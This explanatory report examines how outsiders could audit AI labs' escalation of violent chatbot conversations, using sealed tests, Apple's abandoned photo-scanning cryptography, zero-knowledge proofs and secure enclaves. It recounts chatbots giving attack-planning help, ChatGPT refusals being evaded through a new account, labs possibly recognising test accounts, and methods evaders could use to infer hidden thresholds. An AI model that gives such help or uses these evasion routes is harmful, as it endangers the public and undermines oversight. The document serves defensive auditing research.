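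Canaries can expose false records, but not a lab that actually treats test accounts more carefully. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) examines the worst case, in which the company can spot every test. The auditor then needs an independent idea of what honest answers would look like. An AI lab's auditor could get this by rereading a random sample of real case files. If the lab handled every planted case correctly but made mistakes in 15% of the sampled files, the auditor should suspect that it had recognised the tests.

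The auditor could also copy the comparison between diesel emissions in the laboratory and on the road, by running 100 cases through accounts that the lab knows about and 100 similar ones through hidden accounts. If the lab got 98 right on the known accounts and 80 on the hidden ones, the gap of 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points, would be too large to attribute to chance.

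All of this assumes an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a company that colludes with one of several cooperating auditors. Using two auditors with separate test suites would make such collusion harder to hide, but would also double the cost.

### Refusing is not escalating

Outside groups already test chatbots with violent requests, but mostly measure whether the chatbot refuses. In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots. Eight of the ten were willing to help plan attacks, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. On average, the chatbots enabled violence about three-quarters of the time and discouraged it in 12% of cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Anthropic's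 Claude discouraged users in 76% of cases, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

Labs have released newer models since then, so the rates are probably out of date. More importantly for escalation, the testers could not see whether anyone at the companies had read the conversations. A chatbot may refuse every request while the lab ignores the user, or give dangerous help to someone whose account a reviewer is about to close.

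In April 2026, Mark Follman simulated planning a mass shooting on ChatGPT, in an experiment described in Mother Jones (2026). After meeting refusals, Follman opened a second account, which took about a minute. On that account, ChatGPT gave tactical advice before becoming more cautious. When Follman asked OpenAI whether its review system had flagged the account and, if so, what had happened next, the company declined to answer.

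The experiment is good evidence that ChatGPT's refusals were unreliable that day, but it doesn't show how the escalation process handled the conversation. The software may have missed it entirely, or a reviewer may have read it and dismissed it because Follman had told ChatGPT at one point that the questions were for journalism. An outsider would need OpenAI's records to find out what happened.

Follman worried that publishing the results might give attackers a roadmap, but decided that anyone could already run the same tests. Transcripts help evaders more than an overall pass rate, so an auditor with access to the lab's records should publish only the rate.

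### The test of alerts to parents

Outsiders can observe one kind of escalation, the alerts ChatGPT can send to a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's. OpenAI says that its software and trained reviewers both help decide when to send them. A tester who controls both accounts can test the whole process without seeing the company's records. Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, found in October that alerts about suicide or self-harm frequently took more than 24 hours to arrive.

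In 2026 the group's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, ran a much larger test, described in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked them to parents and held conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, some lasting an hour. No parent received an alert. In separate tests lasting weeks, two older accounts produced four alerts. Two arrived within OpenAI's target of an hour, one was three hours late and one was three days late.

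The institute concluded that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any one conversation is. This is plausible, but the accounts also differed in other ways. The new accounts were free, while at least some of the alerts came from paid accounts. OpenAI also told the institute that accounts had to be linked for about three hours before alerts would work, a condition it added to its help page only afterwards. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less time, but others had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts, so the delay cannot be the whole explanation.

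News coverage made the result look more precise than it was. The headline of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) suggests a success rate of less than 1%. But psychiatrists had judged that only 251 of the 450 prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline number, which is a lower bar than alerting a parent. The prompts also came from one account, where a single alert could reasonably cover many messages. An auditor needs prompts labeled for the exact decision under test, which in this case is whether to alert a parent.

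### Building a sealed test suite

A sealed test of police referrals would need the lab's permission, but a few senior people could give that permission without knowing the accounts, cases or dates.

The auditor would begin by reading the lab's secret criteria and writing pairs of scenarios, one just above the threshold and one just below. The scenarios in each pair should be as alike as possible except for one fact that matters under the criteria. For example, both might describe the same attack, but in one the user is clearly drafting a novel. To test for bias, other pairs could differ only in something that should not matter, such as the user's religion or dialect.

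The lab should get credit for a pair only if it handles both halves correctly. A lab that escalated everything would catch every planted threat but fail every pair in which only one half was above the threshold. Reviewers who tossed a coin for each half would get about a quarter of those pairs right.

Experts would then label each case without consulting one another or seeing the lab's decisions. They should judge separately whether the lab's criteria require escalation and whether a sensible company would escalate. The first judgment tests the lab's adherence to its criteria, and the second tests whether those criteria are adequate. If the lab follows its criteria in dismissing a case, but every expert would have called the police, the staff have followed a bad rule.

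Testers would need accounts that look ordinary, with months of chats about homework, recipes and work emails, at varied times of day and in several languages, before anything worrying appears. Some scenarios should unfold over several conversations, because OpenAI considers patterns over time. Others should start with a ban and continue from a new account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. All this is expensive, but the parent-alert test showed that results from brand-new accounts are hard to interpret.

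Finally, the tests must stop before anyone calls the police. Futurism raised the danger of swatting, in which someone fakes a threat in another person's name so that armed officers raid that person's home. A careless audit could cause such a raid by accident. To prevent this, a neutral third party could hold the list of test accounts. Before every police referral, the lab's software would query the third party, which would confirm within seconds whether the account was on the list. Staff would learn that a case was a test only after they had decided to refer it.

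If that check failed, the lab would still have to make the call, because someone could die if the threat was real and the call was delayed. Test accounts should therefore carry only the details of testers who have agreed to the risk. The auditor should also make arrangements with the police and prosecutors beforehand, since typing a threat may itself be a crime.

### How many tests a lab should pass

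The arithmetic is the same as for an auditor's sample of case files. A lab that follows its rule 95% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.95<sup>60</sup>) of passing 60 independent tests without a mistake. A perfect score on 60 tests is therefore good evidence that the lab follows its rule more than 95% of the time on cases of that kind.

But if passing requires a perfect score, a lab that follows its rule in 99% of cases would still fail almost half the time. A larger suite that allows a few mistakes separates good labs from bad ones much better.

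| How often the lab follows its rule | Chance of passing 60 tests with no mistakes | Chance of passing 200 tests with at most four mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 55% | 95% |
| 97% | 16% | 28% |
| 95% | 5% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.2% | Less than 0.01% |

The auditor should set the pass mark before the tests, at a level the whole process can realistically meet. In the earlier invented example, the software and both reviews together caught about 89% of threats, so that lab would have only about a 0.1% chance of escalating all 60 planted threats. The auditor should also report results for each stage, so that the lab knows whether to fix its software or train its reviewers.

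These figures hold only if the tests are independent. Suppose the auditor writes 12 scenarios and makes five versions of each by changing names and places. If the lab always handles all five versions alike, the 60 tests count as only 12, and a lab that follows its rule 95% of the time has a 54% chance of a perfect score.

A high score also applies only to the kinds of threat the auditor thought of. Real evaders may write in ways no expert anticipated.

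### Leaks, workload and disagreement

Testers can usually use each test only once, because reviewers remember striking cases and engineers may use them to improve the classifier. The lab might also train its next chatbot on the test conversations. Testers could opt out of training, but if few ordinary users do so, that setting could make the testers' accounts easier to spot. Running the classifier in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor, could hide test cases from engineers, but human reviewers would still have to read the cases they judge.

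Auditors therefore need new cases every year, which makes it hard to tell whether a lab has improved or the tests have become easier. They could reuse cases that the software never flagged, since no reviewer has seen them, but then the lab wouldn't learn about those failures and couldn't fix them. A reasonable compromise is to give the lab one example of each type of failure and keep several similar cases sealed for next year.

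Staged threats also take up reviewers' time. Two hundred tests would hardly be noticeable among the 100,000 flags in the invented example, but only 94 real threats reached the second review. If the auditor planted 100 staged ones at that stage in the same period, about half of the serious threats there would be fake, and reviewers who knew this might treat a frightening conversation as a drill. Spreading the tests over a year would reduce the number to about eight every four weeks. A few tests may even help keep reviewers alert, just as airport X-ray machines occasionally show screeners fake images of weapons to keep them alert.

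Disagreement among experts is harder to deal with. Mother Jones cited a Wall Street Journal report about a Texas teenager who spent hours asking ChatGPT to imagine him attacking his school. OpenAI's leaders chose not to contact the authorities, and the company knows of no violence by him since. Some experts would surely have called the police, while others would have seen a disturbing fantasy.

Wrong labels can make a good lab fail a strict test. If experts mislabel 5% of the cases, even a lab that handles every case correctly has only about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 60 cases. The auditor should therefore use only cases with near-unanimous labels to decide whether a lab passes, and should publish how often the experts agreed. The Youth AI Safety Institute did not calculate that rate for its assessment.

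The disputed cases are still useful for testing consistency. An auditor could submit two versions of the same borderline case a month apart, from different accounts, and see whether the lab makes the same decision. If the decisions often differ, the outcome depends on which reviewer is on duty, and the auditor can report that without deciding which reviewer was right.

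## Apple's photo-scanning plan: a public threshold with a secret list

In August 2021 Apple announced a system to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people upload to iCloud, its online storage service. Software would count matches against a fixed list, so the result wouldn't depend on which reviewer was on duty. Apple's staff would be unable to look at any match until an account had about 30. The company planned to publish that number, keep the list secret and enforce the threshold with cryptography. It abandoned the plan in 2022 without launching it, but the design is still the fullest published explanation of how cryptography could enforce an escalation threshold.

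### From a photo to a voucher

The system first uses software called NeuralHash to compute a short code, or fingerprint, from a picture. The fingerprint is meant to stay the same if someone resizes, crops or compresses the picture. Caudill (2021) explained that the older tool PhotoDNA gives altered copies similar fingerprints, while NeuralHash gives them identical ones, which makes encrypted matching simpler. NeuralHash cannot identify what a picture shows, so it would not detect new abuse images.

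Apple could not legally hold the abuse images, so child safety organisations such as NCMEC would supply the fingerprints. Apple would keep only those submitted independently by at least two organisations under different governments. It would then blind the list, scrambling each entry with a secret number so that no user could read it, and build the same list into every iPhone's operating system.

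With each photo uploaded to iCloud, the phone would send a voucher, an encrypted packet containing a low-resolution copy of the photo. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes a voucher that Apple could begin to open only if the photo was on the list. The method uses points on an elliptic curve. It is easy to multiply such a point by a number but infeasible to recover the number from the result.

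Let *G* be a fixed public point and *H*(*y*) the point computed from a fingerprint *y*. Apple chooses a secret number α, publishes *L* = α*G*, and replaces each fingerprint *z* on the list with α*H*(*z*). The phone looks up the entry *P* in the position where a match for its photo would be. (The real protocol checks two positions.) It then picks random numbers β and γ and computes

*Q* = β*H*(*y*) + γ*G* and *S* = β*P* + γ*L*.

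The phone sends *Q* and uses *S* to lock the voucher's outer layer. If the photo is on the list, *P* equals α*H*(*y*), so

*S* = αβ*H*(*y*) + αγ*G* = α*Q*.

If the photo is on the list, Apple can use α to calculate *S* from *Q* and open the outer layer. Otherwise, α*Q* is unrelated to *S* and the voucher stays locked. The user doesn't have α, so they can't find out which happened.

### Splitting the key

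Opening the outer layer would give Apple a still-encrypted picture and one share of the key. The phone would use the same key for all of an account's pictures and never send it whole. With this technique, called secret sharing, Apple could rebuild the key only if it had enough shares.

Suppose the key is the number 7 and any three of five shares should recover it. Choose a curve of degree two that has the value 7 at *x* = 0, such as

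*f*(*x*) = 7 + 2*x* + *x*².

The five shares are the points (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) and (5, 42). Only one such curve passes through any three of them, so three shares reveal its value at zero. With the first three, the calculation is

*f*(0) = 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7.

Two shares are not enough to find the key, because the curve 9 − *x* + 2*x*² also passes through (1, 10) and (2, 15), but its value at zero is 9. Some curve fits both points for every possible key. Real systems replace ordinary numbers with remainders after division by a large prime, or something similar, so that two shares leave every possible key equally likely. To require *t* + 1 shares instead of three, the phone uses a curve of degree *t*.

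Apple could still have counted the vouchers whose outer layer opened and learned that someone had, say, four matches. To prevent this, the phone would have added synthetic vouchers that opened like real matches but contained useless shares. Apple could have told the two apart only once the real matches passed the threshold. Open Privacy's *A closer look at fuzzy threshold PSI* points to an analysis that disputes how well this would have hidden the count.

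Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would check the low-resolution copies with a second, independent fingerprint. Human reviewers would then look at the copies and, if they confirmed that the pictures showed abuse, disable the account and report the user to NCMEC or a similar body in another country.

### Why Apple could publish the number

In its security review of the plan, Apple (2021) promised users and researchers more information than any AI lab gives about its escalation threshold.

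| Part of the design | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Matching software | Researchers, by inspecting the code on a phone |
| Threshold of 30 | Everyone |
| List of known images | Child safety organisations; Apple would hold only fingerprints |
| A fingerprint of the whole encrypted list | Everyone |
| Number of matches in an account | Apple, but only above the threshold |
| Which photos matched | Apple, but only above the threshold |

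The fingerprint of the whole list is a commitment. Users could compare the fingerprint on their phone with the one on Apple's website, which would expose any attempt to give one person a different list.

Someone who knew the threshold could try to keep fewer than 30 known images in iCloud, much as bank customers split deposits to stay below $10,000, but they could not see how many matches they already had. Bhowmick and colleagues insisted on hiding the count because a user who could see it could add test images, watch whether it changed and gradually work out the list. Keeping the list secret therefore depended on giving users no feedback, which an AI lab does whenever it refuses a request, issues a warning or bans someone.

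Users could also avoid detection much more easily by switching off iCloud Photos, because the system covered only photos on their way to iCloud. The designers accepted that a dishonest user could always withhold data. Publishing the threshold of 30 gave such a user little extra help, and it let everyone else check that Apple had not quietly lowered it to 3.

### How Apple reached one in a trillion

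Apple said it would always set the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account was below one in a trillion. In its tests, NeuralHash wrongly matched 3 of 100 million ordinary photos, or about one in 33 million. To be cautious, Apple assumed a rate of one in a million, which is about 33 times higher, though Apple described the margin as two orders of magnitude.

If a library has *N* photos and each has an independent chance *p* of a false match, the expected number of false matches is λ = *Np*. The chance of at least *t* is then very close to

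Σ e<sup>−λ</sup>λ<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!, added up from *k* = *t* onwards.

With *p* at one in a million, keeping this chance below one in a trillion requires a threshold of at least 8 for a library of 100,000 photos, 15 for 1 million, and 28 for 5 million. Apple arrived at 30 by assuming that every library was larger than the largest one it stored.

That choice protects innocent people very well but lets more guilty ones through. Someone with 20 known abuse images would never reach a human reviewer, even though 20 matches in an ordinary library could hardly be an accident. Apple's review does not estimate how many offenders the threshold would miss.

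Outsiders could not check the error rate either. Open Privacy, a Canadian research group, objected that nobody outside Apple knew anything about the test photos and that NeuralHash might perform differently on different kinds of image. Apple also tested about 500,000 pornographic images, which seem most likely to cause false matches, and found none. By the rule of three, the rate for such images could still be as high as about six in a million, so this test could not confirm Apple's assumption of one in a million.

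The assumption of independence matters more. Suppose someone takes a burst of 40 almost identical photos, and NeuralHash gives them all the same fingerprint. If that fingerprint happened to be on the list, the burst would count as 40 matches, because the protocol counts photos instead of distinct fingerprints. On Apple's assumption, the chance of this is one in a million per burst, so a person with 100 bursts would have a chance of about one in 10,000. The second fingerprint and the human reviewers would almost certainly clear them, but strangers might have seen their private photos first.

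### Collisions, governments and an unreadable list

Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's existing software and published it. Others soon produced pairs of different images with the same fingerprint, known as collisions. Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one.

Collisions raised the fear that someone could send innocent-looking pictures to a victim and get the victim's account flagged. The attacker would need fingerprints from the hidden list and more than 30 matches in the victim's account. The second fingerprint was there to reject such images, as Educated Guesswork noted, and human reviewers would see that they were harmless. Collisions were therefore a weaker threat to innocent users than they first seemed. The extraction was a more lasting problem, because evaders can study a matching method that runs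 on every phone.

The fear that governments would extend the list was harder to answer. The cryptography would enforce the 30-match threshold whether the list contained abuse images or political leaflets. Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha of Princeton University had built a similar system before Apple announced its own. In a Washington Post article described in MacRumors' *University Researchers Who Built a CSAM Scanning System Urge Apple* (2021), they called the technology "dangerous" and warned that a service could simply swap in a different list.

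Apple answered that two organisations under different governments would have to submit the same picture before it went on the list, that its reviewers would report only child abuse, and that it would refuse any government that asked for more. These safeguards would hinder a single government acting in secret. But two governments could cooperate, and a law could override Apple's promise to refuse.

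Users also had no way to check what was on the list. The published fingerprint would prove that everyone had the same list, but not that it contained only abuse images. Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) called this lack of accountability the heart of the problem, and added that NCMEC's internal process was not transparent either. Apple offered to let an auditor confirm, at a secure site on its campus, that it had built the list only from the organisations' submissions. The audit would have detected any entry Apple added itself, but not a wrong picture submitted by the organisations.

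Apple's rivals offered users less. Boston University noted that existing scanning systems had the same flaw, though those systems did not promise users privacy. Scheffler and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of moderation in encrypted services, found 82 designs that required users to trust something held on a server. They credited only four, including Apple's, with a concrete proposal for making the system transparent.

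Five years later, Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk (2026) pointed out in *Analyzing Cryptography in Context* that critics had largely accepted Apple's security proofs, because most of their objections concerned matters the proofs did not cover. They also found a new leak, which would have existed even if the protocol enforced the threshold perfectly. Apple's design stored photos with convergent encryption, which encrypts identical files identically, so someone with access to the stored files and a copy of a known image could look for accounts that held it, including accounts far below the threshold.

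### Letting outsiders certify a secret list

Mayer and Kulshrestha later worked on fixing the design they had criticised. With Sarah Scheffler, they proposed three additions that would let the public check such a system (*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, 2023).

One lets outside groups certify the list with a threshold signature, which applies the idea of secret sharing to signing. Five child safety groups could each hold a share of a signing key, with at least three needed to sign a list. Each user's phone would reject a list without a valid signature. Users would still not see the images, but a government that wanted to add a picture would have to persuade or deceive three of the groups.

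Another method lets the company prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list without revealing what is on it. Apple could have done this for a famous protest photo, for example. But someone has to name the picture first, so this would not expose a censor who targeted an obscure leaflet. The company would also have to refuse requests about illegal images, or offenders could use the proofs to learn which of their pictures were on the list.

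The remaining addition ensures that users eventually find out if the system wrongly revealed their photos. The notice is delayed because an immediate one could warn a real offender before the police acted. Innocent people can then complain, and a large number of complaints would show that Apple's one-in-a-trillion figure was wrong.

Scheffler and colleagues describe the protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing designs. The greater difficulties are probably organisational. Several groups would have to examine the same material, which few bodies may legally hold, and protect their shares of the key. They would also have to sign every update, so a slow or cautious group could delay the addition of new images. Above all, the signature replaces trust in Apple with trust in the groups. The researchers acknowledged that technology alone could not fully solve the problem.

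### What happened after Apple dropped the plan

Apple postponed the launch in September 2021, about a month after the announcement, and abandoned the plan in December 2022. It also introduced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos, which prevents Apple from reading them. In an August 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child safety group, Apple explained its decision in terms very similar to its critics', arguing that scanning everyone's private files would create new openings for data thieves and that searching for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance.

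Victims of abuse then sued Apple for not scanning. Two women using the names Amy and Jessica filed a class action in 2024 on behalf of about 2,680 people, seeking $32.8 billion, according to 凤凰网's *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责，328亿美元CSAM集体诉讼被驳回* (2026). Judge Noël Wise dismissed it on 14 July 2026. She held that no existing law requires companies to look for images of child sexual abuse and that lawmakers would have to fix the problem, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026). West Virginia sued Apple separately in February 2026, and that case will stay in state court, according to Douglas's *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* (2026).

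*CSAM-Streit* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that, as of July 2026, Apple warned users about nude images but did not check what they stored in iCloud. The company that offered the most checkable threshold therefore now has none for photos stored there. Apple took less legal risk by dropping the system than one might expect, since it had no duty to look for child sexual abuse images. An AI lab could draw the unwelcome lesson that secrecy attracts less criticism, because Apple's detailed public design gave critics far more to attack than other companies' secret scanning did.

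### Conversations have no list

AI labs can use fingerprints to identify known images among uploads, and OpenAI already matches files against known ones. A lab could also match known texts, such as attackers' manifestos, though many people who paste those into a chatbot are students or journalists. But someone planning violence usually describes the plan in their own words, so the lab needs a classifier that estimates danger. Scheffler and Mayer suggest that a weaker response or more transparency may be appropriate when detection is less certain.

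Apple's counting method also works badly for threats. The hypothetical detector from earlier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, which is 1,000 times the error rate Apple assumed for photos. For a user with 1,000 harmless conversations, the lab would have to wait for 15 flags to meet Apple's one-in-a-trillion standard. That calculation assumes the errors are independent, but a crime novelist could trigger 15 false flags in a week. A person about to attack a school may mention it only once.

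Vouchers would not hide much from a lab either, since its servers normally process each message in readable form to answer it. Secret sharing could still limit what staff see. For example, a lab could encrypt the conversations its reviewers had dismissed and split the key between itself, a regulator and an auditor, so that none of them could read the files alone. This would protect people only if the lab also deleted its readable copies.

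Certification is the method best suited to AI labs. A lab could show its secret criteria to several outside groups, perhaps including mental-health experts and a civil liberties organisation, and publish a cryptographic commitment to the text with their signatures. This would show evaders only who had signed, not the criteria.

The signatures would show that those groups had approved the criteria, but not that the lab applied them to users' conversations. Apple's design let researchers check part of this by inspecting the software on their own phones. A chatbot's classifier runs on the lab's servers, where researchers cannot inspect it, and moving it to users' phones would give evaders a copy to test against.

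## Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware: proving a hidden rule was applied

A lab can use zero-knowledge proofs or secure enclaves to prove facts about how it used a classifier on its servers, even though researchers cannot inspect that classifier.

### Fixing the rule, then proving each decision

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) explains how an organisation could keep a decision rule secret and still prove that it applied the same rule to everyone.

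The organisation first publishes a commitment to its rule, which Kroll and colleagues compare to a sealed envelope. It runs the rule through a mathematical function that produces a short fingerprint, then publishes the fingerprint somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper. Nobody can work out the rule from the fingerprint, and the organisation cannot find a different rule with the same fingerprint. If a court later demands the rule, the judge can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the rule hasn't changed. This works equally well for a numerical cut-off and for ten pages of written criteria.

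An organisation could still commit to gibberish or claim to have lost the text. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an authority could then assume the worst, as courts may when someone destroys evidence. A lab could also publish commitments to five versions of a rule and later reveal the most flattering one. To prevent this, outsiders should accept only one numbered commitment at a time for each rule.

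A commitment alone does not show that anyone used the rule. To show that, for each decision the organisation commits separately to the rule, the facts of the case and the outcome. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that applying the committed rule to the committed facts gives the committed outcome.

### Three chats and a hidden cut-off

Suppose a lab flags any chat that scores at least *t* = 0.82. It appends a long random string to the cut-off and publishes the fingerprint of the result. Without the random string, an evader could compute the fingerprints of all 101 cut-offs from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched.

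Three logged chats score 0.91, 0.40 and 0.83, so the correct flags are 1, 0 and 1. To prove this, the lab multiplies everything by 100 and turns each comparison into a subtraction. For a flagged chat, the score minus the cut-off must not be negative. For an unflagged one, the cut-off minus the score minus 1 must not be negative:

91 − 82 = 9, 82 − 40 − 1 = 41, 83 − 82 = 1.

Proof systems use remainders after division by a huge prime number, so a negative result turns into an enormous positive one. The lab therefore has to show that each difference is small by writing it with seven binary digits. For example, 9 is 0001001 and 41 is 0101001. Each digit *b* must satisfy *b*(*b* − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do. If the lab had wrongly flagged the chat that scored 0.40, the difference would be 40 − 82 = −42, which turns into a number far too large to write with seven binary digits.

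The lab now has a list of equations, including one that ties the cut-off to the published fingerprint, and it must prove that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. In many systems, software encodes the equations as a polynomial, commits to it and checks it at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. The random point is chosen from vastly more than *d* possibilities, so a false claim would almost certainly fail the check. Added random numbers keep the checked values from revealing the cut-off. The result is a small file that anyone can verify, even years later.

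### What the decisions reveal

Although the proof itself reveals nothing about the rule, anyone who learns the three scores and flags can work out that *t* is above 0.40 and no higher than 0.83. If the lab published 1,000 scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two scores on either side of the cut-off would be about 0.002 apart on average. An evader who could choose the scores and see the flags would need only seven chats to find a two-decimal cut-off, because each chat can halve the remaining possibilities.

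The lab can avoid this leak by keeping the scores and flags inside commitments too and proving only a total, such as "we flagged two of these three chats". Users know what they typed but not how it scored, so an evader would learn almost nothing from a total over millions of chats. Critics would also learn little about whether the cut-off was sensible, since a lab with a cut-off of 0.99 could produce an equally valid proof.

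The toy proof also leaves the scores unchecked. A lab could give a dangerous chat an invented score of 0.10 and then prove, truthfully, that 0.10 is below the cut-off. To rule this out, the lab must also prove that the classifier it committed to produced that score from that chat. The proof then has to cover every multiplication inside the classifier, so the size of the model matters a great deal.

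### Small classifiers

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, an early system for this. A company commits to its training data and its model's weights (the numbers the model learned), and proves that training on the data produced those weights. An outsider can then propose a calculation on the hidden data or weights, and the company publishes the answer with a proof.

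The team tested ZkAudit on MobileNet v2, an image classifier, and on a small recommender system. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision, but anyone could check the proof in about 10 milliseconds. Testing whether the recommender was suppressing a particular film cost between $0.42 and $10.59. A fuller audit, which retrained the recommender to see how different inputs would have changed its suggestions, cost $8,456.

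An outsider could ask an AI lab how many conversations scored just under its cut-off. But some requested calculations could reveal the cut-off itself, so someone would have to vet the requests. ZkAudit hides a model's weights but reveals its architecture, the way its parts fit together. It also cannot detect tampering with the training data that happened before the company committed to it.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) turns existing proof tools into a repeatable audit process called ZKMLOps. In its example, a bank proves to an auditor that an approved model produced its credit scores. Proving one decision took about 0.74 seconds for a neural network with 7,800 parameters, and about 7.8 seconds for image classifiers with up to 3.5 million. At 0.74 seconds per decision, 31 computers like those used in the tests could prove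 the decisions for all 100 million conversations in the earlier invented example in four weeks. At 7.8 seconds, the job would take about 320 computers. A lab with a small classifier could therefore prove every decision, even though proving takes roughly 100,000 times as long as running the smaller network.

The proof covers a rounded version of the model, and rounding can change a result by up to one part in a thousand. A chat that scored 0.8205 on the original model might therefore fall just below 0.82 on the rounded one. The simplest solution is to use the rounded model for the real decisions as well.

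A more serious problem is that a lab could prove things about one model while serving users a different one. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap and cite the Volkswagen scandal as a precedent. They suggest using secure hardware to certify the running service, or keeping a tamper-evident record of everything the model receives and produces.

### Large language models

OpenAI monitors conversations with reasoning models as well as classifiers, and the reasoning models are much harder to prove. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey, credits a system called zkLLM with the first proofs for a language model of 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters.

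| System and model | Parameters | Time to prove | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKMLOps, simple statistical model | 110 | 0.4 to 0.6 seconds | 21 to 33 kB |
| ZKMLOps, small neural network | 7,800 | 0.74 seconds | 21 kB |
| ZkAudit, image classifier (one training step) | 3.5 million | 47.5 to 328 seconds | 9 kB |
| zkLLM, Llama-2 | 7 billion | 388 seconds | 183 kB |

The lightweight method in the same paper takes milliseconds because it checks only selected paths through the calculation. But its proofs are about 3.4 MB and include some of the model's weights. A lab could send the proofs to a confidential auditor, but publishing enough of them might help evaders reconstruct the classifier.

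*NanoZK* (2026) divides the model into pieces and proves each one separately, which keeps each proof to about 3.5 kB. However, the attention calculation, which relates the words in a text to one another, takes longer to prove as models get wider.

The fastest recent result for a large model is from *Sable* (November 2026). It proves a 64-layer language model's computation on about 4,000 tokens, roughly 3,000 words, in 92 seconds after a one-time set-up of about 24 minutes. Proving time depends on the total length of the text and hardly at all on how much of it the model wrote. That suits escalation, where a model reads a long conversation and returns a one-word verdict. However, *Sable* does not yet have a working zero-knowledge mode, so it cannot guarantee that a proof hides the rule.

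Even if that mode ran at the same speed, proving all 100 million conversations in four weeks would take about 3,800 such machines. Proving a random sample of 1,000 would take one machine just over a day. The sample could show that the lab usually follows its rule, but if only a few cases were falsified, it would almost certainly miss them.

The lab also must not control which conversations are in the sample. Kroll and colleagues propose that software calculate the sample by combining a secret number that the organisation committed to in advance with one it could not predict, such as the result of a public lottery draw. The lab could use the same method to choose low-scoring conversations for random human review. Evaders could not predict the choice because they would not know the secret number, and an auditor could later confirm that the lab had not picked convenient cases.

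### Criteria that depend on a person

A police referral depends on whether a reviewer thinks a threat is credible and imminent, which no equation can determine. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, October 2026) examines claims that depend on something outside the calculation, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. It proves that no method can verify every such claim while keeping the underlying data secret, however long the checker takes.

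Suppose a company claims to have a secret file that an expert would approve. A dishonest company can pick any file, pretend the expert approved it and send the same messages an honest company would send. The checker can tell the two companies apart only by asking the expert about the file, which requires knowing what is in it. So, in the worst case, any method that reliably catches the lie also exposes the file. Some claims may still be provable without revealing the file, but a lab cannot count on finding such a proof for every criterion.

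Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around the problem, which is to have the expert sign each answer with a digital key. A zero-knowledge proof can then check the signature without revealing the file. At an AI lab, reviewers could sign every judgement, and the lab could prove that it had called the police in every case that a reviewer marked as credible and imminent, without exposing any conversation. If managers had to sign too, the record would also show who had overruled whom, which OpenAI and the families of the Tumbler Ridge victims still dispute.

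A signature proves that someone made a judgement, but not that they made it carefully or free from pressure. If the lab holds the reviewers' keys, it could sign for them. An outside body should therefore issue the keys, and reviewers should keep them on devices their managers cannot use.

### Running the rule in an enclave

An enclave avoids the slow arithmetic of a proof by running an ordinary program in memory that even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read. When the program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that never leaves the chip. An outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the agreed program's. The chip also signs a fresh random number from the outsider, so the lab cannot reuse an old signature. This procedure is called remote attestation.

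*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a secure hardware enclave to let an auditor and an AI company work together without trusting each other. The auditor sends encrypted test questions into the enclave, and the company sends its encrypted model. Only the overall result comes out, with a certificate that ties it to the fingerprints of the model and the test. An auditor could run a sealed test suite on a lab's classifier this way without seeing the classifier.

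Their prototype ran Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in an Amazon enclave with no graphics processor. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. The team had to compress the model to fit, and the compressed version answered 51% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 59% for the uncompressed one. They expect enclaves on newer graphics processors to cut the extra cost to about five times that of ordinary use. That would be affordable for 100,000 flags, though perhaps not for every conversation.

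An enclave can also apply criteria written in plain English, because the program inside can be a language model that reads them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes this for public agencies that want to hide a scoring guide from applicants who would tailor their applications to it. For each application, the enclave signs a record linking the original document, the model, the scoring guide and the score. An appeal board can then confirm that the agency used the approved guide without revealing the guide to applicants.

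A lab could do the same with its escalation criteria. Arithmetic proofs could in principle work for written criteria too, but they would have to cover every step of a language model's calculation. In April, Bicakci considered that impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters. *Sable* has since made it look much more feasible, but for now an enclave is the more realistic way to keep the criteria secret.

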